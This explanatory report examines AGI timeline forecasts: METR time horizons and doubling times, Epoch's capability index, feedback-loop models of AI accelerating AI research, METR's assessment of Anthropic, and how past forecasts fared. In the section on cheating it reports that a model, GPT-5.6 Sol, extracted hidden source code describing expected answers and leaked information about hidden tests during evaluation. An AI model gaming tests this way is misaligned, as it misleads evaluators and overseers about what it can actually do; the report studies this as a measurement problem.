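Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

If β is 1, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours then has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, because 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The formula would put the 16-hour model's 99% horizon below ten minutes, but METR has too few very short tasks to check that.

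A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 16 hours. Models typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

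The people METR timed also knew little about each project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

### From four minutes to a working week

In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates using 228 tasks. The figures for two later models come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), and *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by Marcus. METR published its newest update on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main result second-hand, citing The Information.

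| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
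| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | Timothy B. Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours | – | Marcus |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week (success rate not given) | – | Faisal |

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why its interval extends to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the estimate was "extremely noisy".

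The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. This should make the newest figure more trustworthy than an extrapolation from the old tasks, though results from the two sets are not strictly comparable.

Estimates of the doubling time also vary. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. METR's January revision, which used later models and tasks, gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Faisal reports about 3.6 months for the November update, close to the four months that forecasters often use.

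The 89-day figure is the least reliable because it covers a short period and depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 by 35% or more and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time, around 70 days, on a separate benchmark of real software bugs. They suspected that the benchmark's estimates of how long people need were too low for the easiest bugs.

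Errors in measuring how long people take on tasks seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results after allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

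### Turning the trend into a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the date at which AI reaches a longer horizon is:

arrival date = start date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

An increase from 16 hours in March 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. These would take 28 months at four months per doubling, ending in mid-2028, or 49 months at seven months per doubling, ending in spring 2030.

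Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, so the same target is two doublings further away. If the horizon were actually 3 hours, the dates would be two or three months later.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
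| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 hours at 80%, March 2026 | Working year | 9.0 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 40 hours, assumed at 50%, September 2026 | Working year | 5.6 | Summer 2028 | End of 2029 |

If the length of tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability doubled every 89 days, METR's fastest rate, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year in November 2027. The choice of doubling time alone changes this date by more than two years.

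Errors in the current horizon matter less, because the formula uses its logarithm. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the date would be about five months later at the four-month rate. Even a tenfold error would delay it by only 13 months. Kwa and colleagues similarly argued that the trend would still lead to long tasks within a decade if their measurements were off by a factor of ten.

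"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" sets its target at tasks that take a person a working month, partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. It projects that AI will reach that target in mid-2029, or in 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continues. Progress since then has been closer to the faster trend.

Nobody has shown that any particular time horizon amounts to AGI. Kwa and colleagues note that a true AGI could have an infinite horizon, because a capable person can keep working on a project for as long as it lasts. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so a forecaster must either pick a finite target or expect the trend to steepen. Raising the target from one working year to ten delays the forecast date by 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by 23 months if it doubles every seven.

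AGI also requires ability outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's 80% horizon in some essential kind of office work was 100 times shorter than in software in March 2026, it was 2.4 minutes. Reaching a working year would then take 15.6 doublings, which would last until mid-2031 at four months per doubling or until spring 2035 at seven.

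The same trend can therefore support a date of 2028 or 2035. Forecasters can reach the company leaders' dates if they use the faster rate and think it is enough for AI to succeed at software tasks half the time, perhaps because it could then do the remaining research. Those who trust the longer historical record and require reliable work in AI's weaker fields can reach 2035 without expecting progress to stall.

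### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives Astra a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

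Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. These rates agree well with METR's recent figures but don't independently confirm them, because the rule came from models that METR had already tested and both measures rely on tests with answers that a computer can check.

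Epoch AI found that progress on several measures clearly sped up in 2024, around the time companies released the first reasoning models. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Extending the index's trend gives a future score, but no score on it corresponds to AGI. At 14 points a year, the leading model would pass 200 in early 2029, and nobody knows what such a model could do. To date AGI, a forecaster would have to convert the score into another measure, such as a time horizon, and then choose what value of that measure counts as AGI.

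Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that equal steps on any measure of AI ability need not be equal improvements. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but the step from 150 to 160 on an index need not be the same improvement as the step from 160 to 170. A higher score is some evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better, or whether progress in ability itself is speeding up. Time horizons at least have units that people understand, but a doubling from one hour to two may still be a very different achievement from a doubling from one year to two.

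A single score also doesn't show where a model is weak. On Epoch's separate indices, Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Tidy tests and real work

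In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to show whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks rarely involve other people or limited resources, mistakes seldom have lasting consequences, and automatic scoring leaves little room for judgment. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in these ways. It also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

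The best reply is that messy work may lower AI's horizon without slowing the horizon's growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. If that holds in general, the formula still works with a lower starting point. But even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the test covers only part of the range Witkin has in mind.

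The November update included work that is harder to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test next is close to what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, so the poor test designs are a reason to doubt that longer coding horizons alone will produce an automated AI researcher.

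Records from inside the companies offer a more direct check. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for vague requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, and Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close it. His more serious objection is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

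OpenAI reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures, with each task length taken as the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

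This is a rough calculation from two success rates in each month, and the 80% figures are well outside the range OpenAI reported. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved. If that work was harder, the figures understate progress. Even so, the pattern supports Marcus's complaint that 50% success is a low standard. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate on METR's tests. If the 80% horizon grows more slowly in real work, forecasts based on the 50% horizon will be too early for any job in which people depend on the result.

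### Cheating and human times

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

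METR concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored attempts at cheating. Counting them as successes makes the horizon too long, while counting them as failures may make it too short, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand, but if newer models cheat more often and in ways that are harder to detect, the measured trend will be steeper than the real one. This would still have only a modest effect on forecast dates unless the cheating were extreme. If the horizon doubles every four months, cheating would have to inflate the current horizon eightfold to make a forecast one year too early.

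Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. This could matter partly because METR counts only successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures lengthens AI's horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling, which makes the forecast dates slightly earlier. He could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the trend would understate recent progress.

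### Slower growth in computing power

All of these dates depend on the trend's causes persisting. Kwa and colleagues name computing power as one factor that could slow it, although better algorithms might make up for part of the loss. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an Epoch AI estimate of a 10,000-fold increase in computing power between GPT-4 and 2030, which implies growth of about 3.7 times a year. By her account, a single cluster might cost $1 trillion by that point. Another year of growth at the same pace would multiply the cost by 3.7 unless chips became cheaper, and few investors or governments could pay it. The new data centres would also need so much electricity that the supply would take years to build.

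Progress may slow before companies run out of money, because part of the speed-up since 2024 probably came from moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of it. A company can multiply a small share many times over, but once reinforcement learning uses much of the company's computing power, that use can grow only as fast as the total.

Running the models is expensive too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. METR now also measures an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than AI for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised. People need roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The models' expenditure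 horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300, so even the best could compete with people only on small budgets. Time horizons leave out this cost, but AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute limit it in their definitions of AGI.

A slowdown would matter more for distant targets than for near ones. Suppose the doubling time is four months until January 2028, when Alexander thinks computing power could start to run short, and eight months afterwards. The 50% horizon in software would reach a working year in about January 2029, only six months later than without the slowdown. For the field that starts 100 times behind and needs 80% reliability, the date would move from mid-2031 to autumn 2034. Limits on computing power are therefore a weak argument against an automated coder by 2028 and a much better one against AGI by 2030.

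AI that speeds up its own development could instead bring AGI sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for signs of this there. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, that pace will be harder to sustain once spending levels off.

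## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend gives the wrong date if the rate of progress changes. AI could speed up progress by taking over more of AI research, because each AI system would help build a better one sooner. Forecasters use mathematical models of this feedback loop to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive.

### How the feedback loop works

Research uplift is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At an uplift of 2, researchers make two years of ordinary progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a company that hands much of its coding and experimentation to AI gets its next model sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

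The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the uplift. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If programming takes 40% of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56. Even instant programming would raise it only to 1.67. Experiments may be harder to shorten than programming, because a training run needs the same chips for the same time whoever designed it. If experiments take 30% of the time and AI does everything else instantly, the overall speedup cannot exceed 3.3. AI could get past that limit by choosing better experiments, which is one reason forecasters focus so much on research taste.

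For the same reason, the amount of code a company writes is a poor guide to its uplift. In July 2026, METR (2026) described two possible explanations for the same eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. Coding might have become at least 23 times faster while extra code had little value, so researchers spent most of the time they saved on other work. Or coding might have sped up much less while extra code was very valuable, so they chose to write more of it.

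The loop must also overcome diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research 60% faster, but the next doubling needs 40% more research. Each doubling then takes 1.4 / 1.6, or 0.875, times as long as the one before. If the first took a year, all the rest together would take seven more years, and ability would grow without limit unless something outside the formula stopped it. With the two percentages swapped, each doubling would take 14% longer than the last, so progress would slow down even though AI was still speeding up research.

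### Cotra's and Davidson's models

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which she built at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it might take to train a human-level AI and when someone could use that much. It did not account for AI speeding up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the result was about 2050 at first and about 2040 after an update.

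In Tom Davidson's model, AI speeds up AI research, and about three years pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The model estimates what AI will be able to do, and companies might take much longer to put it to use. In such a model, early AI speeds up research only slightly and most of the acceleration comes near the end, so slow early progress is weak evidence against rapid progress later.

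### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses the same basic idea to forecast dates. In the December 2025 version of its model (narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2025), AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then the intelligence explosion begins.

The model's main inputs are trends in computing power, the number of human researchers and the current rate of progress. It combines computing power and better algorithms into "effective compute". If a new algorithm lets a company reach the same ability with half the chips, effective compute doubles. As AI takes over more of the research, effective compute grows faster. The authors enter their own estimates and run many simulations to get a range of dates for the automated coder, AGI and superintelligence.

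The hardest input to choose is how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The group first estimated this from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows that changing only the setting for the second uncertainty could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It predicts almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032, between the companies' dates and 2035.

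In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extends the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors trust most, uses coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. They assume that uplift minus one, the part that comes from AI, doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

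Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Other values from the same update give different dates, counting from August 2026.

| Coding uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
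| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The value of 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, which comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Using it cuts AI's present contribution to a twenty-fifth but delays the date by only two years. The date therefore depends more on the assumption of steady doubling than on the starting point.

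There is little evidence for the doubling time. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. He argues that the growth rate will be about right even if employees exaggerate AI's benefit, as long as they exaggerate by the same amount each time. But the 1.25 was a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean from the later survey, so the two figures may not be comparable.

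People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it made them faster. Tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups.

A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that a company with no programmers might still produce nothing, however productive AI makes each programmer. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. If even a small part of the work still requires people, uplift could reach 20 without any company being willing to fire its programmers.

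All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made the researchers more confident. But the same people chose the inputs each time, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. The researchers tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift values.

### How the authors' dates moved

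Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing it. In the published version, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The group's medians were already later than those dates at publication, and they have since moved both earlier and later.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
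|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI 2028 | AGI 2031 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Automated coder late 2029; AGI December 2030 | Automated coder early 2032; AGI start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder mid-2028; AGI about mid-2029 | Automated coder mid-2030; AGI about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher 2027, previously about 2030 |

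The delay in December 2025 came largely from the new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. A significant reason was that the AI Futures Project now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

By April 2026 they had moved part of the way back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including METR's revised measurements and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change of judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months. Both men's AGI medians moved about a year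 and a half earlier, giving the approximate dates in the table.

They also adjust their final forecasts by hand. In August Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for errors in the model and shortages of data. His co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The group also announced that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out any slowdown by governments or companies, so these systems could appear later than forecast.

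The largest revision came in November, after METR examined Anthropic's internal data. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, quotes the group's announcement that all its authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had thought progress had only about a 4% chance of accelerating as it did.

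In January, Lifland's median for AGI was the start of 2035. This change brought him close to the companies' dates. His median for the superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years in under four months, and the biggest reason given was METR's report on a single company, Anthropic. If METR has misjudged Anthropic, much of the revision should be undone. The blogger thezvi also expects very fast progress, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

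Press reports from the start of 2026 gave a very different impression. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, relaying The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had set 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was December 2030 at the time, but some readers took the report to mean that he had moved it to 2034. In the post the article quotes, he wrote only that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The 2034 date was not his, and was probably a central estimate from the new model. By April the group had replaced these forecasts with earlier ones.

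### One remaining distance, several dates

A simplified example shows how much the loop can matter. Suppose that in December 2026 AGI is still eight years of unaided progress away, and that research uplift is 1.3. If uplift minus one doubles every D years, the progress made after T years is the area under the uplift curve:

progress = T + 0.3 × (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

AGI arrives when this reaches eight.

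| Uplift from December 2026 | AGI arrives | Uplift on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2034 | 1 |
| Stays at 1.3 | Early 2033 | 1.3 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 20 months | Spring 2031 | 2.8 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 5 months | Early 2029 | 11 |

The same distance can therefore lead to a date close to the companies' or one close to 2035. The five-month doubling time is Kokotajlo's estimate for coding uplift, though uplift for all research may grow more slowly. The 20-month doubling time fits METR's (2026) survey of people who use AI tools. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. These figures imply that uplift doubled about every seven months in the first year and would double about every 20 months in the second. METR's staff, who knew of the earlier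 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied.

When uplift grows this fast, the arrival date depends little on how much progress remains. If AGI were 20 years of unaided progress away instead of eight, the forecast in the five-month case would move back by only about eight months, to autumn 2029. With uplift fixed at 1.3, it would move from 2033 to 2042. People who expect a strong loop can therefore accept most of what the sceptics say about the weaknesses of current AI and still forecast AGI this decade.

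Bottlenecks have a larger effect. If the need for experiments capped uplift at 3, AGI would arrive in early 2030 instead of early 2029 in the five-month case with eight years remaining. With 20 years remaining, it would arrive in early 2034. The dispute about computing power for experiments therefore matters most to people who think much work remains before AGI.

### What METR found at Anthropic

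Company staff supply most of the evidence on uplift, so METR's assessment of Anthropic is unusually valuable. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw information about how the company trains its models, figures on computing power and the results of unreleased models, and they interviewed staff.

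The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

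METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. The total increase in speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI accounts for about 0.7 times the old rate, which makes research uplift about 1.7. If the eight-year example started with an uplift of 1.7 instead of 1.3, AGI would arrive in summer 2028 with a five-month doubling time and in early 2030 with a 20-month one.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish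 wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if the figure were right for the tasks people had in mind, speeding up 46% of the work 12-fold would make the work as a whole only 1.7 times as fast.

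Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's finding. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Whether the figure is just below or just above two hardly affects a forecast of AGI, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

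METR had disagreed with Anthropic about automated research before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

### Other measures and other explanations

The remaining company figures are self-reported. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work and did it instantly, with nothing else changed, uplift would be 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced that it had built an AI research intern.

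Google's leaders have made similar claims without figures. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. The post also reports that in November OpenAI rated one of its Astra models "High" for AI self-improvement.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed that approach before AI could do much research. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is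 behind can speed up by copying methods that already work elsewhere, but only until it catches up.

Naam's strongest evidence is that AI's 80% time horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI is still measured in minutes. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold. Part of that gap arises because an expert in a field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. The rest suggests that AI is a long way from running research projects by itself.

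His figures are compatible with METR's, because researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant. An assistant that often fails can still save time if people quickly notice the failures and take over. AI can therefore be much less reliable in the early part of the loop than in the later part, when it would have to work without people. Naam's evidence is a better argument against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 than against an uplift of 1.7 today.

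Uncertainty about AI's research taste is another reason to doubt that uplift will keep growing quickly. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary, unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But models also produced useless test designs for METR, which suggests that their taste is still poor on some tasks. If AI chooses well only when a computer can check the answer, people will still have to decide what to study, and this will limit how fast research can go.

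METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

Another year of data should help settle how fast uplift is growing. Starting from 1.7 in December 2026, uplift would reach 4.7 by December 2027 if the part that comes from AI doubled every five months, but only 2.1 if it doubled every 20 months. An index that could detect a doubling of Anthropic's pace should be able to distinguish these two cases, unless the companies deliberately slow their work before then.

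## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives. But researchers, forecasters and company leaders have also predicted smaller steps, and the dates they gave for many of them have passed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year ahead. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the group's own scenario.

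Three of the benchmarks they use are FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests competitive programming; and SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem: median about 2054 | December 2024 | Proofs announced September and November 2026 | Too slow by about 28 years | Todd |
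| Forecasting Research Institute panel | FrontierMath: most below 32% by end of 2026 | About August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow by over 60 points | Todd |
| Same panel | LiveCodeBench Pro: average well below 23% by end of 2026 | About August 2025 | 53% by end of 2025 | Too slow by over 30 points | Todd |
| Same panel | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | August 2025 or later | Reached April 2026 | Too slow by 8 months | Todd |
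| The panel's superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | August 2025 or later | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow by at least 5 months | Todd |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath: 40% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | 40.7% | Under 1 point | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified: 88% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | 80.9% | Too fast by 7 points | Epoch AI |
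| AI Digest survey | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn $16 billion a year by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half | Epoch AI |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by end of 2025 | 2025 | Missed | Too fast, by an unknown amount | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | January 2025 | Missed, though coding agents spread | Too fast, by an unknown amount | AI Forecast Ledger |
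| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | April 2024 | Missed | Too fast, by an unknown amount | AI Forecast Ledger |
| *AI 2027* | The scenario's figures for 2025 | April 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast by about half | AI Futures Project |

### Researchers and the open mathematics problem

If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of the events they forecast should happen before their median dates, so one early arrival is only weak evidence that they are poorly calibrated.

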